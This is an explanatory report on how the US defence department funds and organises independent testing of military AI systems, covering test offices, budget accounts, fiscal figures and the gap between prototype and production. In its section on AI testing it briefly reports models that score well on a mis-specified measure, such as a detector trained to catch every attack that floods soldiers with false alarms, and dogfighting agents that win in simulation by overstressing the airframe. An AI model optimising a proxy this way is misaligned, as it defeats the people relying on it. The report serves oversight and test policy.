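# Funding and institutional arrangements for testing military AI systems before deployment

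## What is independent testing of a military AI system?

Testing of a military AI system is independent when the people who run the tests or judge the results answer to neither the company that built the system nor the office buying it. Armed forces test new systems before relying on them. Early tests find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and later tests show whether ordinary troops can do a job with the system in conditions that resemble war.

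The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses the term AI broadly, for machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The term covers both desk software and the software that steers a drone. One example is Maven, a project the department set up in 2017, which picks out objects in imagery and video so that military commands can find them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the department had listed 378 uses of AI by February of that year.

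### Developmental, live-fire and operational testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Contractors and the government both do developmental testing during design, to learn how the design performs before production or deployment begins. In live-fire testing, the government shoots at a vehicle or aircraft carrying its normal fuel and ammunition to learn whether the crew would survive. It also fires new missiles at realistic targets to learn how lethal they are.

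*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a system is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A system is effective if it accomplishes the mission, and suitable if troops can keep it running, maintained and safe. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing under this law, a restriction that matters a good deal for AI.

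The Javelin, a portable antitank missile, shows how the kinds of testing fit together. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of 13 weapon programs, describes its history. Early testing produced reliability figures for the launch unit. The U.S. Code also requires missile programs to pass lethality tests early enough for engineers to correct a faulty design before production grows beyond the first small batches. In 1993 the Army ran the initial operational test and judged the Javelin suitable for combat. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "operational test office"), which oversees such tests for the Secretary of Defense, disagreed. It rejected the early reliability figures as unrealistic and found that the launch unit had failed its reliability standard.

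In further testing, the office insisted that soldiers carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Some of those missiles then failed to leave the tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. By 1997 the Javelin had gone through more than 50 design changes since its operational test. The Army thought that technical tests had covered the changes and planned no further operational test until 1998, over a year into full-rate production. The office insisted on one beforehand, and that test gave added confidence that the changes had done no harm.

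### Who tests, and whom they answer to

| Body | Part in testing | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Builds the system and does much of the developmental testing | Its own management, and the program office through the contract |
| Program office | Manages and pays for the purchase; runs developmental tests or reviews the contractor's data | The acquisition officials of its service |
| Service test agency | Plans and runs operational tests | The leadership of its service, outside the program office |
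| Operational test office | Approves operational test plans for major programs, analyses the results and reports on them | The Secretary of Defense, with reports to Congress |

Each service divides the work slightly differently. The service test agencies include the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. A separate office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. Congress allows the director of the operational test office to advise on developmental testing but not to be responsible for it.

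How much testing a program faces, and from whom, also depends on its acquisition pathway, the set of rules under which the department runs it. Four pathways matter for weapons testing:

- **Urgent capability acquisition** is for pressing needs in a current or expected conflict, usually with fielding in under two years.
- **The middle tier pathway** is for rapid prototyping or rapid fielding, within about five years.
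- **Major capability acquisition** is the traditional route for large weapon programs, with formal decisions at each milestone.
- **Software acquisition** is for software that developers release and update in short cycles.

The department also has pathways for business systems and services. GAO compared the test policies with the practices of leading commercial firms, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. It found some of those practices in the rules for the software and urgent pathways, but they were largely missing from the rules for major capability and middle tier programs, which receive most of the weapons funding.

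### The 1983 origin of the operational test office

Before 1983, the officials who bought weapons also oversaw their operational tests. One complaint that reached Congress, according to Jen Kirby's feature *Test subject*, was that missiles were tested against dummy targets instead of anything resembling a Soviet jet. At a hearing in June 1983, Senator William Roth, a Delaware Republican, said that contractors want to reach production as fast as possible, as do the officers and civilians in the Pentagon, "because their names, their reputations are at stake" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). Roth did not object to haste as long as someone independent checked what the weapon could do.

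Congress also had trouble learning what the tests had found. The data sheets it received left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses, according to auditors' testimony on Roth's bill, summarised in GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*. Lawmakers created the office that September, over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders. Twelve years later, in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), Senator David Pryor, who helped write the law, spoke against an attempt in the House to abolish the office and described the old arrangement as "students grading their own exams".

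The office has always had critics. In 1993 an advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that it promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail and limited the services' discretion. Program and service officials in the 13 cases GAO studied often called the extra testing a poor use of time and money. GAO disagreed, finding that the office had made tests more realistic and thorough, and that its independence made this possible. The cases are good evidence that extra tests found real faults, but weaker evidence on whether each fault was worth the delay, which was mostly what the two sides disagreed about.

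### Four parts of independence

A tester's independence depends on at least four things: who chooses the tester, who pays, who sees the data, and who can delay fielding (giving the system to units for real use). A tester can be independent in one respect and quite dependent in another, as testers are under the American rules for major programs.

U.S. rules are fairly strict about who may conduct an operational test. A service test agency runs the test, and the director of the operational test office must first approve the plan in writing. Under the U.S. Code, no employee of the contractor may help conduct the test, except in jobs such as maintenance that the contractor would also do in combat. A company that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. Developmental testing has no comparable restrictions, and contractors routinely test their own products.

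The program under test, however, pays for its own operational and live-fire tests, from whichever budget account applies at that stage. The director can refuse to approve an underfunded test plan, but the money belongs to the program office, and every added test uses some of that office's time and budget.

The director can access all Department of Defense records and data that the director considers necessary, and Congress must receive the director's report on a major program exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it. Access matters because people can interpret the same results differently. After the Air Force sent Joint STARS, a radar aircraft, to Bosnia, its testers called the aircraft "suitable with deficiencies", while the operational test office called it unsuitable as tested. The aircraft had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria. The right of access covers only data the department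 holds, though, and a contractor may hold a great deal that the department never bought.

The power to delay a program is limited. A major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches) until the initial operational test is complete and Congress has the director's report, but the report does not have to be favourable. The office found the M1A2 tank unreliable and unsafe, with a turret that moved without command and a machine gun that fired inadvertently, and the department approved full-rate production anyway. The restriction also applies only to production. If the department sends a system into operation early, the director only has to report as soon as practicable. A production limit is poorly suited to software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Since December 2025, an alternative test pathway, set out in the notes to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and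 Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, has also exempted designated programs and new software programs from the initial operational test.

### Why AI strains the system

Conventional testing relies on the fact that the behaviour of physical machines mostly changes smoothly, so testers can measure it at chosen points and estimate what happens in between. Where it does not change smoothly, engineers usually know why. For instance, they expect trouble near the speed of sound and test there.

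Machine learning removes much of this, because developers do not write out the procedure that the system follows; the model learns it from a large number of examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, issued in February 2025, is the department's fullest account of what this means for testers. A tiny change in the input can produce a sharp change in the output, which the guidebook calls brittleness, and in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Because failures can occur at inputs between those tested, the usual statistical methods make a model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately, and find the worst case by deliberately searching for inputs that make the model fail.

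Testers of an AI system also need to know what went into the model, because its performance depends on the training data and how closely they match the place of use. A model trained on one kind of terrain or target may do badly on another, and a tester who has never seen the training data will struggle to predict where. The guidebook therefore recommends "data cards", short records of where data came from, how developers processed them and what is wrong with them. It also notes that contractual rights to the data can affect test planning. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (2025), published a month later by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that contracts require suppliers to share information about design techniques, partly so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI" they had not been told about.

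Even a good score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector whose maker earns a bonus for catching every attack. Training will penalize missed attacks heavily, which will increase false alarms. Soldiers may end up with a detector that gives too many false alarms to be usable, even though it would be a success on the contractor's own measure.

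AI systems can also change after they are tested. The Javelin's 50-odd design changes took about four years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates to arrive "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Some systems may go on learning while in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental test office, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and concludes that testing must continue after fielding. A pass applies to one version of the model under the conditions of the test, so someone has to check whether it still holds for the next version.

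The Air Combat Evolution program faced all of these difficulties. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for high-risk research, developed AI agents for dogfighting that consistently beat human pilots in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before live flight. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots aboard who could switch them off. The software kept changing during this period, so there was never one fixed version to certify. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine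 learning*.

Accounts differ on whether safety pilots overrode the AI. At the launch of the CNAS report, Wallin said that the novel manoeuvres that had excited developers in simulation gave test pilots reason to "shut off the autonomy" in the air. According to Kohler's account for the Air Force, nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's program manager said that pilots had not needed to take control during the earlier flights either. Wallin gave no dates or numbers, so the reported overrides are weak evidence. The missing structural limit, which meant an agent could win in simulation by flying in ways that might break a real aircraft, is better supported because the program's own manager described it.

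None of this was independent operational testing. DARPA was sponsoring the agents it was helping to test, the people in the cockpit were test pilots, not typical users, and the program manager declined to say who won, citing classification. Yet DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said the program's successes contributed to the decision to go ahead with a fleet of autonomous combat drones. A developer's own tests can influence a purchase worth billions of dollars well before a service test agency sees the product.

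The guidebook and the CNAS report propose the same main remedy, which is to involve testers and operators early and keep them involved. GAO now recommends much the same for weapons generally. The advice is sensible, but it makes testers less independent, a drawback its supporters rarely discuss. In 1997 GAO listed two trends that could weaken the operational test office: its staff were joining program managers' working teams, and developmental and operational testing were merging. A tester who has spent two years helping to shape a model is not in the best position to fail it. Shanahan's suggestion that front-line units might have their own qualified AI testers in wartime raises a similar worry, because such a tester would answer to a commander who needs the system working that day.

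Repeated testing also costs more. The Department of Defense acknowledges on the same web page that a wider scope of testing may raise costs and lengthen schedules. Where the program pays for its own tests, the program office has to pay again for each new version of a model.

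## Which budget accounts pay for which tests?

Congress divides defence money into separate budget accounts, each with its own purpose and time limit. A program office that has to test every new version of a model can therefore have millions left in one account and still be unable to pay for a test that must be funded from another.

Three accounts matter most for testing:

| Account | What it buys | Time to commit the money |
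|---|---|---|
| Research and development (formally "research, development, test and evaluation", or RDT&E) | Design, prototypes and most testing before a service accepts a system | Two years |
| Procurement | Finished equipment for the troops | Three years (five for ships) |
| Operation and maintenance | Running costs, such as fuel, repairs and minor software fixes | One year |

The department commits money, or "obligates" it in budget language, by signing a contract or placing an order. It has two years to commit research money, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition. Once that period ends, it has five more years to pay bills on existing commitments, but it cannot start new work with the money. A fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

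Programs can also secure procurement money further ahead than research money. Under the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 2A, Chapter 1* (2008), a research request covers only one fiscal year's work, and the first increment of a new multi-year project usually covers nine months or less. A procurement request covers the full cost of the items. A program that plans an operational test for its third year therefore depends on money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

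The purpose statute, a federal law dating from 1809, keeps the accounts separate by allowing agencies to spend an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it. An official who charges a test to the wrong account must correct the error by charging the right one. If the right account is empty, the official may have broken the Antideficiency Act, which carries disciplinary and criminal penalties. The department can move money between accounts only where Congress has authorized it.

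The regulation applies this principle by requiring the program office to split a software project that needs more than one kind of money into separate tasks and budget each one by its purpose. If there is real doubt about which account should pay, the office must use the research account.

### Budget activities 6.1 to 6.8

Within the research account, the department sorts spending by type of work (Sargent, *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, 2022). Officials refer to these categories, called budget activities, as 6.1 to 6.8. The 6 stands for research and development, the department's sixth major program. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 2B* defines each activity, and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research budget lines, gives the amounts.

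| Activity | Work | Testing it can include | Fiscal 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Study with no specific product in mind | Scientific experiments | 2.4 |
| 6.2 Applied research | Finding out whether a solution to a known military need is feasible | Trials of early laboratory hardware | 7.9 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes that show a technology can work | Field experiments and tests in a simulated environment | 17.5 |
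| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes of particular systems, before full development | Evaluation in a realistic operating environment | 42.4 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering a system to meet approved requirements | Live-fire tests and the initial operational test | 36.5 |
| 6.6 Management support | Upkeep of ranges, laboratories and test aircraft | Facilities and staff that many programs share | 12.0 |
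| 6.7 Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in the field or approved for production | Tests of the upgrade | 69.0 |
| 6.8 Software and digital technology pilot | Buying, developing, running and improving software with one kind of money | Technical evaluations | 1.6 |

The amounts include money from a separate 2025 budget law but leave out the Golden Dome missile defence fund, which has its own entry.

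Only the definition of budget activity 6.5 mentions independent operational testing by name, which helps explain why the AI dogfights over California included none. Apart from management support, all of DARPA's money is in 6.1 to 6.3, and 6.3 is for proving that a technology is feasible, not for developing equipment for service use. A 6.3 project should aim to move into a regular purchasing program within the department's five-year plan, but under the definition such projects "do not necessarily lead" to one. Until a service funds it under a later budget activity, a successful prototype has no obvious budget for an operational test.

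The pilot, budget activity 6.8, is the exception to much of this. It lets selected software programs pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single activity, so program managers do not have to decide which account a software update belongs to. It is a small part of the research account, at $1.6 billion.

### From a service's plan to a vote in Congress

A program office usually has to ask for test money about two years before it can spend it. Senior officials first set priorities. Each service then turns those priorities into a five-year spending plan, called a program objective memorandum, and normally sends it to the Secretary's office in the summer, more than a year before the fiscal year begins. The Secretary's staff and the White House budget office review the plans through the autumn. The President is supposed to send the resulting budget to Congress by early February.

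Congress then has to pass an authorization act, which sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. If Congress hasn't passed the appropriations act by October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending near the previous year's level and generally rules out new programs.

The budget process often runs behind its official schedule. The department released its fiscal 2026 request on June 30, 2025, three months before the fiscal year began. Its research list for fiscal 2027 is dated April 2026. Neither law had passed when the Congressional Research Service reported on the fiscal 2027 request later that year, so the fiscal 2027 figures below are requested amounts.

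The five-year plan gives some indication of future funding but does not guarantee it. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) forecast $137.8 million for the operational test office's main budget line in fiscal 2027. The request two years later was $101.4 million, about a quarter less.

This timetable works better for missiles than for AI models. A program office that learns in the spring of 2027 that its supplier will retrain a model every month has already missed the regular budget for fiscal 2028, so it can either move money it already has or wait for the next budget.

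### Which account pays for each test

Under the regulation, the account that pays for a test depends on whether a service has accepted the system for operational use. The research account pays for nearly all testing before acceptance. After that, procurement or operation and maintenance usually pays, unless the system changes enough to need development again. The table follows the rules in Volume 2A.

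| Test or item | Account that pays |
|---|---|
| Developmental tests, by the contractor or the government | Research |
| Initial operational test and live-fire tests | Research |
| Prototypes and early production units for those tests | Research |
| Early production units beyond the number needed for testing | Procurement |
| Ordinary ammunition and tactical missiles from stock, used up in development tests | The account that bought them; the program need not repay it |
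| Other items used up in development tests | Research |
| Acceptance and quality-control tests of items bought for the troops | Procurement, or operation and maintenance |
| Tests to show that a factory can make an approved item | Procurement |
| Retest after an update that extends what the system can do | Research |
| Retest after a smaller update, if it needs developmental testing or an independent operational test | Research |
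| Smaller update that needs neither | Procurement if the item is still in production; otherwise operation and maintenance |
| Minor software release without extensive testing | Operation and maintenance |
| Trials after acceptance, to work out tactics | Operation and maintenance for people and support; that account or procurement for the equipment |

Early production causes some confusion because programs can use two accounts to buy systems from the same factory line. If an independent test agency will use a system for testing, the program should buy it with research money and identify it in the budget. If the system is going straight to a combat unit, the program buys it with procurement money. A program that wants four extra drones for a longer operational test therefore cannot simply take them from its procurement budget.

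Updates matter most for AI, and the 2008 rules fit them poorly. The rules classify an update by whether it extends the "current performance envelope", meaning the limits of what the system can already do. This is fairly clear for an aircraft engine, since engineers can compare thrust or range before and after. It is much less clear for a target-recognition model retrained on images of a new type of vehicle, because a program manager could call the result a new capability while someone else could call it a slight improvement to an existing one.

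If a smaller update needs developmental testing or an operational test by an independent agency, research money has to pay for the test, the improvement, and any upgrade kits used in testing. Procurement money can then buy the remaining kits. A program that has finished development may have no research money left to pay for an update that needs an independent test.

Under the regulation, program offices are supposed to coordinate formally with the director of the operational test office before concluding that an update stays within the envelope and needs no such testing. This gives the director a say when the program might prefer to call the update routine, but only if the program office raises the matter and the director has staff to review it.

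The rule is looser for software outside weapons. A release counts as maintenance if it is a further version of the basic product without significant performance improvements or extensive testing. This is slightly circular because the classification depends partly on how much testing a release needs, which is what a tester would want to decide. A retrained model can look like a minor release in the version history but behave differently in ways that only extensive testing would reveal.

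A service can also field software before it meets all its requirements. The research account then keeps paying for the development and tests needed to meet them, even though troops are already using the early version. This part of the regulation suits AI rather well because it allows fielding in the middle of development, provided that the program has written down what the finished system should do.

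The department can buy a commercial product with procurement or operation and maintenance money if the product works without modification. Software with an annual fee counts as an expense, which research or operation and maintenance money can cover. But if a product needs an operational test to determine whether it is effective and suitable for military use, it no longer counts as off-the-shelf under the regulation, and the whole effort belongs in the research account. The regulation also allows field units to try out unmodified commercial products with operation and maintenance money, for example to work out how to organise around them. A unit could therefore run a trial of a commercial AI assistant from its ordinary budget, but a formal test of the same assistant would need research money.

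### Program money, standing budgets and range fees

A single test usually draws on several budgets. Suppose the Army wants an operational test of an AI targeting aid for an armoured vehicle. The program office pays for the test vehicles, the instruments fitted for the test and the extra work the test creates. It sends the money to the government testers through an internal order, such as a military interdepartmental purchase request. Because the money comes out of the same budget as development, a cost overrun in the software can leave less for the test.

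The Army's test organisations also have budgets that do not depend on any one program. For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $63.6 million to support operational testing. According to HigherGov's *Support of Operational Testing*, a page from a company that republishes budget data, this money funds the Army's Operational Test Command. Another $62.3 million went to the Army Evaluation Center. The soldiers in a test add little to the program's bill, because the operation and maintenance account pays a combat unit's ordinary expenses even when the unit helps with a test.

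The other services also have standing test budgets. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation Capability* shows that the department requested $30.9 million for the facilities and operations of the Navy's test force in fiscal 2026. HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* lists $13.9 million to help the Air Force's test centre conduct the tests that Congress requires for major programs. That is not much for a whole service's major programs, so the program offices presumably still pay most of the cost. Because the two budgets cover different things, their sizes do not show which service takes operational testing most seriously.

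Research money, mostly in 6.6, funds the major ranges that exist mainly for developmental and operational testing. Operation and maintenance money funds ranges that mainly support training or tests after acceptance. The Army's line for test ranges and facilities was $436.7 million in fiscal 2026, about seven times its line for operational test support.

Ranges charge their users as well. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2003, Congress set a goal for the services to pay the overhead of their major ranges, including maintenance and modernisation, out of central test budgets. A program inside the defence department should pay no more than the direct cost of its use. If a drone program books a range for two weeks, it pays for the extra staff hours, fuel and data collection that its test requires, but not for the runway's upkeep. The department can also charge private companies that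 use the ranges for some of the overhead, on top of the direct costs.

The arrangement keeps fees down, but it leaves the range dependent on its standing budget for anything new. If a range lacks the computing power to replay thousands of hours of sensor data through an AI model, it normally cannot charge the purchase to the first program that needs it. Either the service has to invest in advance, or the program has to pay for special equipment itself. Fees also give a program office some reason to keep a test short, since it is charged for every extra day on the range.

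The operational test office has its own account in the appropriations act, separate from those of the services and the defence agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The services cannot cut this money to pay for their own programs. But the account mainly pays for oversight, including analysts, travel, technical support and cybersecurity assessments. It does not give the director a large reserve to pay for tests that a program office has declined to fund.

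### What the Test Resource Management Center can certify

The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges and facilities, comes closest to reviewing test funding as a whole. It reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the services, and defence agencies with testing duties, to send the Center their proposed test and evaluation budgets before they go to the department's comptroller.

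The Center's director then reports to the Secretary of Defense on whether the budgets are adequate and certifies those that are. The director also decides, separately, whether to certify that the budgets give balanced support to the Center's long-term plan for test resources. If the director does not certify a budget as adequate, the Secretary must report to Congress on how the department proposes to respond.

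This gives the Center some influence, mainly because a service does not want Congress to read that its test budget is inadequate. But the Center cannot add money to a service's budget, and the Secretary can send an uncertified budget to Congress. The director's report is also due at the end of January, shortly before the President's budget is due and after most of the bargaining is over.

The certification also provides little information about any particular AI system, because in practice the review covers shared capacity, such as whether the ranges have enough staff, instruments and space. A service can be correctly certified as having enough money for its ranges even if one of its program offices has planned none to retest a model. Whether a program has budgeted for enough tests is addressed in its own test plan, which the operational test office approves only if the program is on its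 oversight list.

The Center manages its own investment money. Its three main budget lines, for central test investment, test science and a network linking test sites, totaled $2.9 billion in fiscal 2026. This money pays for developing test technology and building facilities, but program offices must still pay the direct cost of using them.

### How much the main test lines receive

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of War's April 2026 list. The fiscal 2026 column includes money from the separate 2025 budget law.

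| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, total | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, whole account | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| – main line, for oversight | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| – live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| – test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | none |
| Pentagon developmental test office | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Central test investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
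| Test science and technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Network linking test sites | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Army test ranges and facilities | 490.2 | 436.7 | 469.7 |
| Army support of operational testing | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 |
| Army Evaluation Center | 73.2 | 62.3 | 65.6 |

The operational test office's main budget line grew from $75.7 million in fiscal 2014 to $135.8 million in fiscal 2024, not adjusted for inflation, according to HigherGov. The department requested $133.5 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $18 million more. The next request would cut the main line by a third from the 2026 level and the office's whole account by two-thirds.

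Some of the missing money may have moved to the defence-wide research account, which has a new $9.0 million line for live-fire testing in fiscal 2027, outside the operational test office. Even if it did, the two live-fire lines together would receive $20 million, down from $108.1 million the year before. No money is requested for the test activities and analyses line, which HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* describes as paying to modernise test policy and methods across the department. Other offices may take over that work under different budget names. The list does not explain the changes, so the fall in funding does not necessarily mean an equal fall in testing.

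The request for test science and technology is more than twelve times the fiscal 2025 amount, a much faster rise than anything else in the table. AI is probably not the main reason, since HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* links the growth in the fiscal 2026 request to more flight tests of hypersonic weapons. For fiscal 2027 the department wants to spend $5.2 billion on the Center's three investment lines, compared with $112.4 million on the office that judges whether weapons work.

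The office's share of the research budget would fall from about 0.16 percent in fiscal 2026 to about 0.03 percent under the request. Programs pay for most tests out of their own budget lines, so this share understates total spending on testing. The drop still shows how far oversight funding could lag behind the work it is supposed to oversee. The request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. Nearly all of that increase depends on Congress passing a separate budget law, so the final amount could be very different.

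Neither the defence-wide list nor the Army's has a line named for testing AI. The operational test office's main line covers some of this work. HigherGov's summary mentions assessing AI and machine learning for cybersecurity, and tools to automate parts of the simulated attacks that the office sponsors. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues much of the department's AI testing guidance, had $330.3 million for demonstration and validation in fiscal 2025, but only $14.1 million in fiscal 2026. A new $387.2 million line for "enterprise platforms" appeared in the software pilot that year, so some of the work may just have moved to a different budget activity. The amount spent on testing can't be determined from these totals.

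The department has no separate budget line for testing AI, just as it has none for testing engines, but a program can pay for AI tests from its ordinary test budget. This makes the spending hard to find. The best place to look is a cost sheet called the R-3, on which programs have to list developmental, operational and live-fire test costs separately. Even there, testing that a contractor does as part of its development contract can appear under product development.

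Programs have to file an R-3 only for money in budget activities 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's line is in 6.4, so its test costs should appear on an R-3. Early AI prototypes in 6.3 and software in the 6.8 pilot are exempt, so Congress can fund them without seeing a separate figure for testing.

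## Why does testing go short between prototype and production?

Testing is most likely to fall short after a prototype has worked but before a service has money to buy the finished system. This period is the transition gap, which defence officials often call the "valley of death". By then the prototype money has usually run out, and there is not yet a budget for an operational test.

The delay risks putting a bad system in the field only when a service finds another way to pay for fielding and nobody finds another way to pay for the test. If a drone waits two years for its test and production money together, troops get it late, but it has been tested.

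Five features of the American system make it more likely that testing will go short between prototype and production. Some, such as the long wait for money, have good evidence behind them. Others follow from the budget rules, but few published cases show how often they matter.

### The wait for production money

A desirable project may stall for 18 to 24 months while it waits for funding, according to a 2005 Department of Defense guide for managers quoted in *Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death* (Lofgren, McGinn and Everhart, 2022). Managers cannot always predict that far ahead which prototypes will work. The department gave a similar figure, nearly two years, in its 2019 *Prototyping Handbook*, which Acquisition Talk quotes in *What does DoD find to be the “biggest challenge” to experimentation?*.

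Both figures describe how long the process takes on paper. Neither is an average across real projects, some of which find money sooner.

Officials can shorten the wait by moving money during the year, but they have less room to do this than they once had. Lofgren and colleagues calculated that such transfers fell from 4.5 percent of the research account in fiscal 2012 to 2.5 percent in fiscal 2020. Meanwhile, about $5 billion of research and procurement money expired each year from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2021. The department seems to have had money, but often in the wrong budget line or too late to use. (Lockheed Martin donated money for the research, and contractors would probably gain from the looser budget lines that Lofgren and colleagues recommend.)

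Congress can also choose to hold up a transition. In October 2022, five years after Project Maven began, an official blamed Congress for stalling the program's move to its new owners (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

### The program office pays for its own test

A program office pays for its own operational test, so the people who most want to field the system decide what to cut when money runs short. Testing comes late in the schedule, after most overruns have happened. Cutting a week of it saves money immediately, while a missed fault may not cause problems until the program manager has moved to another job.

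Air Force and Navy officials told GAO for its December 2025 report on test policy that testers have no money of their own to invest in tools. The Navy's operational testers said that many programs put off testing while they deal with other problems, and that managers have little incentive to contact testers early. GAO also found that acquisition officials tend to start programs with optimistic assumptions about how systems will perform in tests. Managers who expect a system to pass presumably do not budget for a second attempt.

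These interviews are good evidence of the incentive, but they do not show how often managers cut a test to save money. For a major program, the director of the operational test office can refuse to approve an inadequate test plan. Smaller programs, which include many AI projects, often have no such check.

### Innovation units pay for prototypes

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, had awarded 450 prototype agreements worth $5.5 billion by 2024, according to *Navigating the Valley of Death* (Mignano and Mayer, 2025). The average agreement was worth about $12 million. The unit uses "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules and are much quicker to sign.

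The whole department now relies heavily on these awards for prototypes. Between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2022, their number rose from 496 to 4,391 a year, and their value from $2.2 billion to $10.7 billion. Lofgren and colleagues found that over the same period, what they call the "core" innovation funds, which exist to help new technology move from prototype into use, fell from $843 million to $436 million. Other flexible budget lines brought the total to about $7 billion, but much of that money was for other purposes.

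Innovation units have troops try out prototypes, and Mignano and Mayer list experiments under operational conditions as one of the normal routes into service. However, the sponsor of an experiment usually wants to learn what the technology could do, while an independent test agency checks whether it does the job reliably enough. A drone could impress everyone in a week-long experiment and still break down too often for a unit to depend on it.

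A successful prototype can move into production under a streamlined process, without a new competition. It therefore matters who decides whether the prototype succeeded, and the people who paid for it may well be the ones who decide.

The claim that innovation units seldom pay for operational tests rests mainly on the units' purpose and on how the budget activities are defined. There seems to be no public record of how many of the 450 prototypes went through such a test or who paid for it.

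### Updated models fall between two accounts

Under the budget rules, a program whose system is in service can usually pay for a minor software release, but it may have no research money left for an update that needs an independent test. Managers therefore have an incentive to call a retrained model a minor release, which lets them send it to the troops next week. If a tester objects and asks for a proper test, the update loses its funding and the troops keep the old model, which may be worse, so the tester appears to be blocking an improvement.

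Lofgren and colleagues describe a similar problem in the department's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. They call the effort "never done" because its developers keep adding software to a system already in use, and the work blurs the lines between development, procurement and upkeep. They were writing about funding in general and did not study retests, so the argument that a retesting gap exists rests mostly on the rules. Those rules would affect a model that its supplier retrains every month far more often than a radar upgraded every five years.

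### Nobody wants to buy the shared tools

A good simulator, or a large set of labelled images that no supplier has trained on, can serve many programs. The first program to acquire one pays the whole cost, and later programs benefit for little or nothing, so each manager has a reason to wait for another program to pay.

According to GAO, the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, found that the price of digital engineering tools was a barrier for some programs. The Test Resource Management Center can pay for test facilities that are too large for one military department, but only if they meet the needs of several services. A simulator that would help six Army programs but no other service might not qualify. Lofgren and colleagues found that in software development, too, programs too often build and rebuild common tools for themselves.

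The problem can be solved. The Army Test and Evaluation Command has made digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions in the models than on the ground, including in weather different from that day's conditions on the range. The Army's test organisations have their own standing budgets, which may have made this easier.

### A worked example

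Suppose the Army wants an AI module that recognises enemy vehicles in drone video. The costs and events here are invented, but the budget calendar is official. An innovation unit spends $12 million on a prototype, and the module does well in a field trial in April 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2027 | The prototype succeeds, about two months after the fiscal 2028 request was due in Congress |
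| Summer 2027 | The Army adds the module to its spending plan for fiscal 2029 |
| February 2028 | The President sends Congress the fiscal 2029 request |
| October 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins under a continuing resolution, which rules out new programs |
| March 2029 | Congress passes the appropriations act, and the program can pay for a test |

It takes 18 months to reach the first budget that can fund the module, and Congress takes another five months to pass that budget. An independent operational test would cost $6 million: $1.9 million for drones, targets and decoys, $1.6 million for range time, $1.3 million for evaluators and $1.2 million for instruments.

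Nobody has an obvious reason to pay that $6 million in 2027. The innovation unit has met its goal and has other prototypes to fund. The Army's Operational Test Command could run the test, but $6 million is almost a tenth of what Congress gave the Army to support all its operational testing in fiscal 2026. The drone's program office has procurement money but cannot spend it on the test.

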